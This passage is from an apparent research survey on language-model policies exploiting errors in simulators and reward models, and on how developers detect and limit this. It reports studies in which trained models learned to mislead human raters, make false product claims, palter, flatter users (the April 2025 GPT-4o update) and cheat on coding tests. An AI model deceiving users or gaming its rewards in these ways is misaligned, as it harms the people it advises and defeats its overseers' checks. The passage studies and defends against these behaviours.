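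The benchmarks used language models as judges, and the main judge was the model that had proposed the penalties. Two other judges also found that the penalties helped with counselling, but the study included no human ratings.

### A direct score and a simulated course of events

Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that any wrong ranking by a simulator could also come from a faulty reward function. It is therefore plausible that true reward would rise and then fall as a policy is optimized against a simulator, as it can with a reward model, although simulators and reward models make different kinds of errors.

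A reward model can give a higher score to a confident tone without predicting what happens to the user. If a program computes the reward from a simulated result, the same tone helps only if it changes that result, for instance by making the simulator predict that a customer's television has 8K resolution. Fewer features of the text may therefore affect the score, but the simulator can make mistakes at every step of the story. Some reward models fall between the two because they write a critique before giving a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these often outperform reward models that only output a score on reasoning tasks. However, a critique evaluates the answer and usually doesn't predict its consequences.

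Reward models and simulators also take in information about reality at different points. A reward model learns from people's preferences, and its scores have no natural zero, so a score of 1.3 can't be right or wrong by itself. A simulator's prediction that someone will pay off a credit card by December can be compared with what happens. A developer can also add real results to a simulator's prompt during training, as in LM2LM, whereas correcting a reward model usually takes new comparisons and retraining. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining reduced overoptimization, but the gains began to level off after three rounds.

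A simulator's errors can compound because each step of a rollout builds on the last. Errors cannot compound this way in a reward model that scores a finished answer once. Even when a reward model scores each reasoning step, a mistaken score does not become a premise for the next step, although Liu and colleagues report that noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. If the developer cares about long-term consequences, a direct score still has to reflect them, so the reward model may make a single large error where a simulator would make many small ones.

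Reward models usually give the same text the same score every time, whereas a simulator's rollouts vary. Averaging several rollouts reduces this noise and can delay the point at which wrong answers score highest. In the example where $n^\star$ was 23, if all the variation in scores comes from random differences between rollouts, averaging four rollouts per answer halves both standard deviations and raises $n^\star$ to about 270,000. If the variation comes from errors about particular answers that persist across rollouts, averaging leaves $n^\star$ at 23.

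An auditor can also read a rollout. An auditor who has the product table can spot a rollout in which a 4K television displays an 8K picture, and can see how that mistake raised the reward. But a false rollout may be as plausible as a true one, so the auditor needs outside facts to check it. A rollout is not always necessary, since the penalty-writing model in the study by Baldo and colleagues found many recurring faults from outputs and scores alone.

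### A reward model trained on simulated outcomes

The two kinds of error can also combine. In one version of their method, Liang and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings from an evaluator that had seen simulated outcomes. The reward model's score for a conversation $y$ is then

$$\hat r(y) = u(y) + e_{\text{sim}}(y) + e_{\text{RM}}(y),$$

where $u$ is true utility, $e_{\text{sim}}$ is the error in the simulator-informed rating, and $e_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's error in predicting that rating.

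The reward model's error can weaken the protection that blinding provides. Suppose the untrained chatbot calls a television "a perfect match" mostly when it suits the buyer. Purchases succeed 70% of the time after this phrase and 40% of the time otherwise. On a scale from −1 to 1, even a perfectly accurate blinded simulator gives these purchases average values of 0.4 and −0.2. A reward model that reads the conversation but can't check the products may learn to score conversations with the phrase 0.6 higher. The policy can then raise its score by using the phrase in every conversation, without improving any purchases.

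A developer can separate the errors by running the simulator again on the trained policy's conversations. Suppose the reward model, the simulator-informed ratings and true utility all averaged 0.1 before training, and average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 afterwards. The reward model's errors then account for 0.3 of the apparent gain of 0.7, errors in the simulator-informed ratings for another 0.3, and real improvement for 0.1. Fixing the simulator would not change the training reward until the developer collected new ratings and retrained the reward model.

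Simulator errors and reward-model errors don't always add to each other, because the reward model may never learn a rare simulator error. They are more likely to reinforce each other when one model both simulates and grades. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses the same language model to simulate an agent's tools and then grade the whole run. If the model generates a plausible but wrong tool response, it may well grade that response as correct.

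### The curve that is missing for simulators

No published study appears to have measured true utility against KL divergence for policies trained on consequence simulators of different sizes. LM2LM comes closest because it made comparisons at several points in training, whereas Yang and colleagues compared only final real scores for WMRL.

The artificial shop would be a good place to measure the curve, and an experiment there could work as follows.

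1. Choose simulators of several sizes from one model family, and leave the product table out of their prompts so that they make realistic mistakes.
2. Train copies of one chatbot against each simulator, with fresh simulated outcomes at every step and no KL penalty. Train another copy on true utility, to show what the chatbot can achieve with a correct reward.
3. At regular values of $d$, save the chatbot and record its simulated score and true utility in new conversations. If utility has a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a drop of 0.05 takes about 4,000 conversations per saved version.
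4. Count particular faults too, such as false claims about resolution. *CriticHack* (2026) found robot policies that succeeded more often while one specific fault became more common, which an average score would hide.
5. Fit the formulas to the early results and test whether they predict the later ones.

Repeating the runs with longer simulations would show whether compounding errors make the peak come earlier, and varying the number of rollouts per answer would show how much of the decline comes from noise. Best-of-n would be an easier first test, because it needs no training and its divergence can be calculated directly from $n$. Using a larger language model instead of the product table as the source of truth would be riskier, because gains from exploiting any mistake it shared with the simulators would count as real improvement.

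## Comparison with exploiting human raters

Policies can also exploit the mistakes of human raters, and developers use simulated outcomes partly to avoid this. Experiments with human raters therefore show what a developer would gain by switching to a simulator, and whether the same tricks work on both.

### Raters with a time limit

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. They checked the chosen answers against an answer key and the programs against an average of 34 tests each.

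The raters were 35 experienced readers and ten students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

These raters judged the models only before and after training. During training, an automatic reward replaced their judgments. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote two or three simple tests per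 program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong results approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong results became more convincing. The trained reading model invented better evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

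### The critique and the reply

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argued that bugs in the training setup may explain much of this. In the code, the policy received only the beginning of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified almost nine out of ten questions as unanswerable from that much text. The reward models received no passage. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward models lacked the information to recognise it, so training could reward little besides a convincing argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models stuck to one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

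They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

It is less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the full passage again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the full passage explains the large gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the prompts had already removed the decline. In their summary, they blame the missing information entirely, which this comparison does not fully support. They also reran only one of the three settings, and without human raters. In the programming setting, they found shortened problem descriptions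 in about a third of cases and a tight limit on program length, but they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They stand by their conclusion, but they now describe the work as a "model organism", a purpose-built example of a problem, and accept that people may disagree about where intention begins.

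The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since a hurried rater may well judge an argument without checking it. But it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage, because an assistant answering questions about a document normally has it. The original paper also presented its setup as a standard pipeline. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does, and the programming results are somewhat stronger evidence.

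The critique doesn't dispute the human judgments. People approved the policies' misleading arguments and programs more often, regardless of how the policies came to write them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger either, and Carroll also worked on Williams and colleagues' study of manipulation.

### Measuring indifference to the truth

A model can mislead because it has the facts wrong or because its claims no longer depend on the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards whether it is true.

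Their Bullshit Index needs two numbers for each statement. One is the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the statement when it appears as a multiple-choice question. The other is $y$, which is 1 if the model's reply to the customer asserts the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a chatbot gives a 90% probability of 8K resolution to two televisions and 10% to two others. If it tells customers that only the first two have 8K, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it makes the claim about one television from each pair, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A chatbot that reversed every fact would also score 0, because its lies would depend on the truth. The index has no value for a chatbot that calls all four televisions 8K sets, since a correlation requires some variation in the claims.

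Liang and colleagues found that the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355) after training on immediate satisfaction in the artificial shop. They also counted how often the Llama-3-8B chatbot told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| Product table given to the chatbot | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
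| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that training changed what the model reported more than what it estimated to be true.

They also looked at paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards. The loss associated with unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after). A fact-checker would find nothing false in a paltering reply, so the increase in harm would be hard to catch. But the labels are rough. A language model assigned them, and when people labelled replies, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false claims in the table are better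 evidence because they can be checked against the product table.

The paper describes its subject as RLHF, but its chatbots come from the RLHS experiments by Liang and colleagues, where all the ratings used in this training were simulated. The results show what a policy learns from a simulated rater without outcome information. They are evidence about human raters only to the extent that human and simulated raters make the same mistakes.

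### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One case involving real approval occurred in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

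The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is close to the reasoning behind hindsight feedback, although OpenAI proposed to measure satisfaction over time rather than simulate it.

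Before the release, automatic tests had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the model because of the trial results. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, which was much the same thing that the new reward encouraged, so it was unlikely to reveal that they liked them for the wrong reasons.

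OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and the posts report no experiment that tested it with and without the thumbs ratings. The case is good evidence that users can prefer a model that serves them worse, but it provides little evidence of how much of the change came from their ratings.

### People and simulators as targets

A user often has information that isn't in the conversation, such as what they really wanted or whether the ticket ever arrived. A simulator has to guess these things, as does a paid annotator rating someone else's conversation. Chandna and colleagues accordingly treat feedback from annotators and feedback from users as separate problems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when raters observe only part of what happened. The failure comes from the missing information, so a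 simulated rater that lacks the same information would presumably be open to it too.

Tricks that depend on haste should work less well on a simulator than on human raters. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had about a fifth of the time they needed, whereas a language model can process the whole passage in seconds and doesn't get tired. This can also make a simulator a poor stand-in for people, because it may pick up details they would miss, as in the earlier example of bad news buried in a long reply.

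A policy can also query a simulator far more often than it can query human raters. WMRL, the method for training on machine-learning competitions, scores 64 programs per training step. A human rater who spent three minutes on each program would need more than three hours per step. Developers who use paid raters therefore usually collect a limited number of judgments and train a reward model on them, so humans don't rate the behaviors the policy learns later. Feedback from a deployed product is an exception. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even occasional ratings add up to a large number.

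Errors also average out across different people, but not across copies of one simulator. Suppose each phrase a policy might use shifts a rater's score by an amount peculiar to that rater, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a policy finds the phrase that one simulator overrates most out of 1,000, it gains about 3.24 × 0.1, or 0.32. Averaging the scores of 100 different people mostly cancels their peculiarities, so the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the best phrase gains only about 0.03. Averaging 100 copies of the simulator doesn't reduce the gain, because they all share the same peculiarities.

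Averaging ratings over many people leaves the biases that most of them share, such as a liking for confident answers. A policy trained on those ratings should therefore exploit common human weaknesses, while a policy trained on one simulator can also exploit that simulator's quirks. A policy that can tell people apart can exploit weaknesses that only some of them have, like the assistant in the study by Williams and colleagues that encouraged harmful behaviour only in gullible users.

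Using several models as simulators would cancel out some of their individual errors, but models trained on similar text may share others. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a policy trained to persuade one simulated person also worked on models that were not used in its training. It may have found errors that these models share, or it may have become more persuasive in general, and only a test on people could show which.

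People can also change their minds when they find out what went wrong. For example, a buyer who was pleased on the day can report regret a month later. A simulator can only predict regret, and if it predicts the wrong outcome, it will usually predict the wrong feelings about it.

The main argument for simulators is that nobody gets hurt during training. Paid annotators are also fairly safe, because they don't act on the advice they rate. Users do, and some sought deeply personal advice from the sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o. But users also complain, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days of the full release. A simulated customer who never objects gives developers no such warning, however long training lasts.

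Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated users were more positive throughout, with GPT-5.1 overestimating the overall score by 18% of the rating scale. Uniform inflation would not affect training with GRPO, but this inflation is probably uneven. The study also found that people objected when the agent made a mistake, while simulated users changed course without objecting. A policy trained with such simulated users would be penalized too little for its mistakes.

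A simulator can also resemble people in one role but not in another. *AutoSim* (2026) reports on a simulated user of a conversational search engine. The simulated user agreed with human assessors about which results were relevant, but its requests were long and polite, averaging 37.5 words compared with 12.8 for real users.

### Whether the same wording works on both

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues used a crude simulation of a human rater as its reward. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The policy learned to satisfy this simulated rater, and its wrong programs then also passed tests that the students invented themselves.

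In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on both more deliberately. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, judged how convincing each solution was, and the researchers retrained it every round on solutions from earlier rounds.

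As training went on, people with limited time became worse at judging the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that flaws that were harder for the small verifier model to detect were also harder for people. Solutions that the verifier could check more easily were also clearer to people. Because the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong solutions, the experiment shows that deception can carry over from a model to people, but not that ordinary training produces it. Effects may also carry over more easily in mathematics than in other fields, because everyone who checks a solution looks for the same kind of mistake.

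The artificial shop gives a similar result for advice. A chatbot trained only on simulated approval made many false claims, but 200 real participants initially rated it about the same as an honest chatbot.

Other results point to a smaller overlap. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with a role-player produced a large gain in simulation but no measurable difference in people's preferences. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which an AI system could influence a person's beliefs, and had language models predict how far each person's beliefs would shift. The predictions were systematically miscalibrated, and their correlation with the real shifts was about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation between people.

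Strong selection for phrases that work on a simulator can also favor phrases that work on people, even when the two effects are only modestly correlated. Suppose the effects of 1,000 phrases on a simulator and on people are normally distributed and correlate at 0.4. The phrase that works best on the simulator is about 3.24 standard deviations above average there, and on average 3.24 × 0.4, or about 1.3, standard deviations above average with people. That makes it more persuasive to people than about 90% of the phrases. This estimate assumes that the correlation holds for extreme phrases. It could easily be weaker there, because the most extreme scores are the most likely to come from a quirk of the simulator.

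All of these studies concern ratings, judgments or changes of belief. None tested whether wording that made a simulator predict a false outcome also misleads people, so it is unknown how far simulators and people share these errors. Both seem most likely to mistake claims for facts, since a customer who can't see the product table has little more reason to doubt an 8K claim than a simulator that can't see it.

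### Why the overlap matters

Two assistants that give debt advice could both be trained until a simulator predicts that nearly every reader will clear their debts, without either helping anyone do so. One might learn to sound certain and leave out the drawbacks of its plans. The other might learn to end every plan with the same odd sentence about a calendar, which for some reason makes the simulator predict success.

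The first assistant is manipulative because its trick also works on readers, who rate it highly and follow plans they would have rejected with full information. Surveys and user trials would show an improvement, as OpenAI's trial did. A developer who read a sample of its answers might also be fooled, a danger Wen and colleagues point out for any check that relies on human judgment. To find the problem, the developer would have to look at the readers' actual debts.

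The second assistant's strange sentence doesn't change its readers' approval, so a fairly small trial would show that the simulated gain was worthless. The developer has wasted a training run, but few people have been misled. A simulator with quirks that people don't share can therefore be safer to train against, even if it is less accurate overall, than one whose weaknesses are more like people's.

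This holds only if the exploit is in the wording. If the simulator overrates an action, such as moving all debt to a new credit card, readers may follow the advice and lose money because they trust the assistant, even if the wording isn't persuasive.

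## Detecting and limiting simulator exploitation

A developer needs evidence from outside the simulator to tell improvement from exploitation. Real outcomes provide the most direct evidence but take the most resources to collect. Checking against other simulators, altering facts and reading closely take fewer resources and can show where an error lies, but they don't measure true utility.

### Comparing simulated and real results

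The developer saves versions of the policy at regular intervals and collects anchor outcomes for each, by letting real people use it or by running the programs it writes. The simulator then predicts outcomes for the same requests. If the simulated score keeps rising across versions while the real score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the simulator. Both scores use the same requests because real users may bring harder problems than simulated users, which would create a gap between the scores unrelated to training.

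Slow benefits can cause a false alarm. A new budgeting habit might take a year to raise someone's savings, so a check after three months would show no gain even if the simulator's long-term prediction was right.

The comparison can miss exploitation if the outcome covers only part of what matters, for example if readers pay off a credit card by falling behind on rent. An average can hide harm to a small group, such as the gullible 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. If the developer has used some anchor outcomes to correct the simulator, they no longer provide an independent test.

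### An audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a debt adviser on a simulator and counts a reader as a success if they make every planned payment for three months. During training, simulated success rises from 60% to 85%, while anchored success falls from 58% to 55%. The simulator overestimates success by 2 points before training and by 30 points afterwards, so its error grows by 28 points.

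With $n$ different people testing each version, the standard error of the real change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\cdot 0.42 + 0.55\cdot 0.45}{n}},$$

or 7.0 points for $n=100$ and 2.2 points for $n=1{,}000$. If the developer runs enough rollouts to make the simulated scores nearly exact, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows.

| Anchors per version | Real change (points) | Growth in the simulator's error (points) |
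|---|---|---|
| 100 | −17 to +11 | 14 to 42 |
| 1,000 | −7 to +1 | 24 to 32 |

Even 100 anchors are enough to show that more than half of the 25-point simulated gain is false. With 1,000, the developer can conclude that the real gain is at most about one point. Neither sample shows that the adviser got worse, because both intervals for the real change include zero. The developer would need about 4,300 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point drop.

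The developer should stop training on this simulator in either case, since its score no longer gives a reason to continue. The developer should ideally set a rule in advance, such as pausing when the upper end of the interval for the real gain falls below half the simulated gain. At the end of this run, the upper end is 10.7 points with 100 anchors, which is below the limit of 12.5. With larger samples, the developer would have caught the problem earlier. Suppose simulated success was 75% and anchored success 60% halfway through training. The limit is then 7.5 points. With 100 anchors, the upper end is 15.6 and training continues, but with 1,000 it is 6.3 and training pauses.

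Frequent checks increase the risk of a needless pause. If the real gain is exactly half the simulated gain, each check has about a 2.5% chance of triggering the rule, so the chance that at least one of ten checks triggers it could be as high as 25%.

After stopping, the developer can return to the saved version with the best anchored score, but should test it again on new people. If five saved versions are equally good, the highest measured score will be too high by 5.7 points on average with 100 anchors per version, and by 1.8 points with 1,000.

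### Testing on other simulators

Developers can use a held-out simulator to test every saved version of the policy with little compute. They choose this simulator before training and compare gains instead of raw scores, because the two simulators may use different scales. If the policy gains 25 points on the training simulator but only 5 on the held-out one, it has probably learned something specific to the training simulator.

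But this is a false alarm if the held-out simulator is simply worse. For instance, a policy may have learned to ask useful questions that a weak simulated user can't answer sensibly.

The more serious problem is that a held-out simulator can miss exploitation when it shares the training simulator's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its choices higher than reward models from other runs did. A held-out simulator built on the same base model as the training simulator would therefore probably overstate how much of the policy's gain is real.

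A held-out simulator built on a different base model may still share the training simulator's errors, since language models learn from much of the same text. Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator kept three fifths of its gain on other simulators, yet people didn't prefer it to the original assistant. They also kept some language-model judges for testing only, because a policy can learn to exploit both judges and simulated users. The best held-out simulator would get its information from a different kind of source, such as a model fitted to payment records.

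### Swapping the facts or the wording

The developer can test what drives a high score by taking messages from the trained policy and changing the facts behind them. For example, if the chatbot wrote that a television is a perfect 8K match, the developer keeps those words but edits the product table in the simulator's prompt to give the television 4K resolution. The predicted outcome should get much worse. The reverse test keeps the facts the same and replaces the policy's wording with a plain message. This is similar to the paired wording test, but it uses phrases that training produced.

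Doing both gives four predictions. These are invented:

| Predicted chance that the purchase meets the requirement | Television has 8K | Television has 4K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 90% | 30% |
| Policy's message | 95% | 85% |

Changing the facts lowers the prediction by 60 points with the plain message, but by only 10 with the policy's message. The policy's wording has little effect when the television really has 8K, so a test that used only true claims would have missed most of the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes similar stress tests that separate a judge's response to better content from its response to features that a policy can exploit.

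A fact swap gives a false alarm if the fact doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a customer who cares only about price should be equally happy with either resolution. A wording swap gives a false alarm if the wording really helps, as encouragement might for someone paying off debt. Both swaps miss errors about actions, such as when the simulator in LM2LM overrated a change to a training recipe. They also can't test a fact missing from the simulator's prompt.

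### Reading the highest-scoring rollouts

Reading rollouts shows how an exploit works, which a score can't do. The reader starts with the highest-reward rollouts and looks for events that could not have happened or that the advice would not have caused.

The top rollouts from any policy will contain favourable random errors, so a policy can appear to exploit the simulator when it doesn't. One check is to compare these rollouts with the same number of top rollouts from the policy before training. Another is to run the simulator again on the same output. If a strange event disappears, it was probably chance, but if it keeps returning, the simulator has a systematic error that training can reinforce.

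Rare or plausible errors are easy to miss. If 2% of rollouts contain an exploit, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none, and someone who reads 150 still has a 5% chance. Reading the highest-scoring rollouts first helps only if the exploit earns unusually high rewards. *WoVR* (2026), a study of robots trained inside a video-generating model, warns of rollouts that look right but break the laws of physics and make the robot appear to succeed. A language-model simulator's written accounts can mislead a reader in the same way.

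### Ensembles of simulators

If simulators make different mistakes, averaging their predictions leaves less error to exploit. The benefit depends on how strongly the mistakes correlate. For $J$ simulators with errors of equal size and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, Afrin and Shihab give the number of independent simulators that would be equally useful:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

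If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five simulators reduces error as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Averaging 100 is equivalent to averaging 1.98 independent ones, and no number is equivalent to more than two. In the earlier example, picking the best of 16 equally good outputs inflated the score by 0.18. Averaging five such simulators lowers the inflation to 0.14, and averaging 100 lowers it only to 0.13.

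Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models were harder to exploit than single models, and that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some exploits worked on every member. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

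Adding more simulators can't reveal an error that all of them share. If every simulator gives a debt plan a 90% chance of success, the true chance could be 90%, or it could be 60% with every simulator overrating the plan by 30 points. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that scores and disagreements within an ensemble can't identify a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. Outside evidence can also mislead. If people misreport their debts at random, the noise makes it look as if the simulators share an error. A developer can remove this effect by using two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program's check and a separate judge's rating.

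An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for simulation, and pretraining its members separately takes far more. For future work, Zeng and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive option, using existing language models from different families as the simulated users. This adds variety beyond what a higher temperature or a calibrated simulator provides, but it helps less the more errors the families share.

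### Penalties where simulators disagree

A policy can still gain reward under averaging by exploiting one simulator that is very wrong. A stricter method lowers the reward wherever predictions are uncertain. Two projects developed this idea in 2020 for agents that had to learn only from existing records.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

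$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the learned model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ never understates the error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized value can't exceed its true value, so the policy can't look better than it is. In practice, Yu and colleagues used the largest uncertainty reported by any model in an ensemble, which carries no such guarantee.

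The penalty often helped. When a simulated animal had to learn to jump from records of running, the average score was 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 for a similar method without it. But on one set of records from a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) instead ended a rollout as soon as four learned models disagreed too much. For a hopping robot, they compared the policy's value in the learned model with its value in the true environment, which was a physics program. The limits in the table are multiples of the largest disagreement in the recorded data.

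| Disagreement that ends the rollout | Value in the learned model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No limit | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a limit, the learned model overestimated the policy's value by 846 points. A limit of 1 removed the overestimate and gave the best true result, while the strictest limit made learning difficult and gave the worst. Choosing the limit by the policy's value in the learned model would have led to the wrong setting, as with the temperature of the learned Doom game. Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings using trials in the true environment.

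*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later applied MOPO's penalty to real robots. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested similar robot simulators and found that their internal disagreement was higher where errors were larger, but understated the size of those errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that internal disagreement in newly trained simulators was two to four times as high as in the simulator whose penalty setting they reused, so the penalty was too large and policies learned to end the episode instead of walking. A debt adviser trained with too large a penalty could similarly learn to avoid giving advice. The audit also found that a more accurate simulator could produce a worse policy, for reasons that remain unknown. The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded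 data as the original policy, into regions where the measured accuracy no longer applied.

A simple version for language models subtracts the standard deviation of the predictions from their average, one of the rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tried for reward models. Suppose three simulators give a boastful plan a 90%, 90% and 30% chance of success, and all give a plain plan 60%. The boastful plan has the higher average, 70% to 60%, but the standard deviation of its predictions is 28 points, so its penalized score is 42% and the plain plan wins. If the third simulator had made the same error as the other two, there would have been no penalty. It is also uncertain how well disagreement between language models would indicate error. The robot models learned from the same records, so disagreement often showed where those records were thin, whereas two language models might disagree only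 because they interpret a prompt differently.

### KL limits and early stopping

A KL penalty takes little compute and keeps the policy near outputs the developer may have checked the simulator on. It also discourages improvements that require large changes to the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it doesn't correct errors in the reward, and they found that it complements ensembles. The penalty fails when a small change in behaviour can do harm, as with the legal-reasoning model.

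Early stopping has a similar drawback and also requires a way to choose when to stop. A step count copied from an earlier run is unreliable, as *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) showed with 325 training runs in which small language models could cheat on coding problems. The first step at which at least half of a model's attempts involved cheating varied between repeated runs with the same settings, and a model that cheated more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Sampling more attempts per problem made it happen earlier.

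Deng and colleagues then built SimHack, a program that predicts when cheating will take over by simulating the training process rather than the consequences of an output. Fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, it predicted the typical step at which cheating took over under new settings with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with those settings. When they used SimHack to order the training problems, cheating took almost twice as long to take over. These results relied on a detector that recognised cheating in every run. To apply the method to a consequence simulator, a developer would first need enough anchor outcomes to identify the exploit.

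### Refreshing the simulator

New real outcomes can correct the simulator's error, while the other remedies limit how far a policy can exploit it. In LM2LM, after real results for the policy's highest-rated proposals were added, the policy's habit of making the overrated change was penalized instead of rewarded. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a similar loop in which failed attempts by the current policy help retrain the simulator.

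A developer can also search for errors before the policy exploits them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this as a game. One player looks for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. This targets the errors a policy could exploit, but measuring the gap requires real outcomes. If the policy gives debt advice, real people would have to follow plans chosen because the simulator might mispredict the plans' results.

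When a language model is retrained on real outcomes, its prediction can be correct but worded differently from the recorded outcome. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) addresses this by rewarding predictions whose meaning, as measured by another model, is close enough to what happened. The data came from three to six of the agent's own attempts at each training task. On household tasks in a text-based world, this training raised the agent's success rate by 19.6 points, even though the reward never depended on success. However, the same model learned both to predict and to act, and no separate simulator scored it, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of training prevents exploitation. In the customer-service tasks, some of the outcomes treated as real came from a language model playing the customer.

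Refreshing the simulator is slow when outcomes take a long time to observe. If each round of debt advice takes a year to evaluate, training must either pause or continue on old information. Refreshing may also have to be repeated as the policy changes. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model against known habits, the policy mostly developed new ones. WMRL's correction, which rescales predictions using real results, doesn't require retraining the simulator, but it can't reverse a wrong ranking.

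### Policies that model their evaluator

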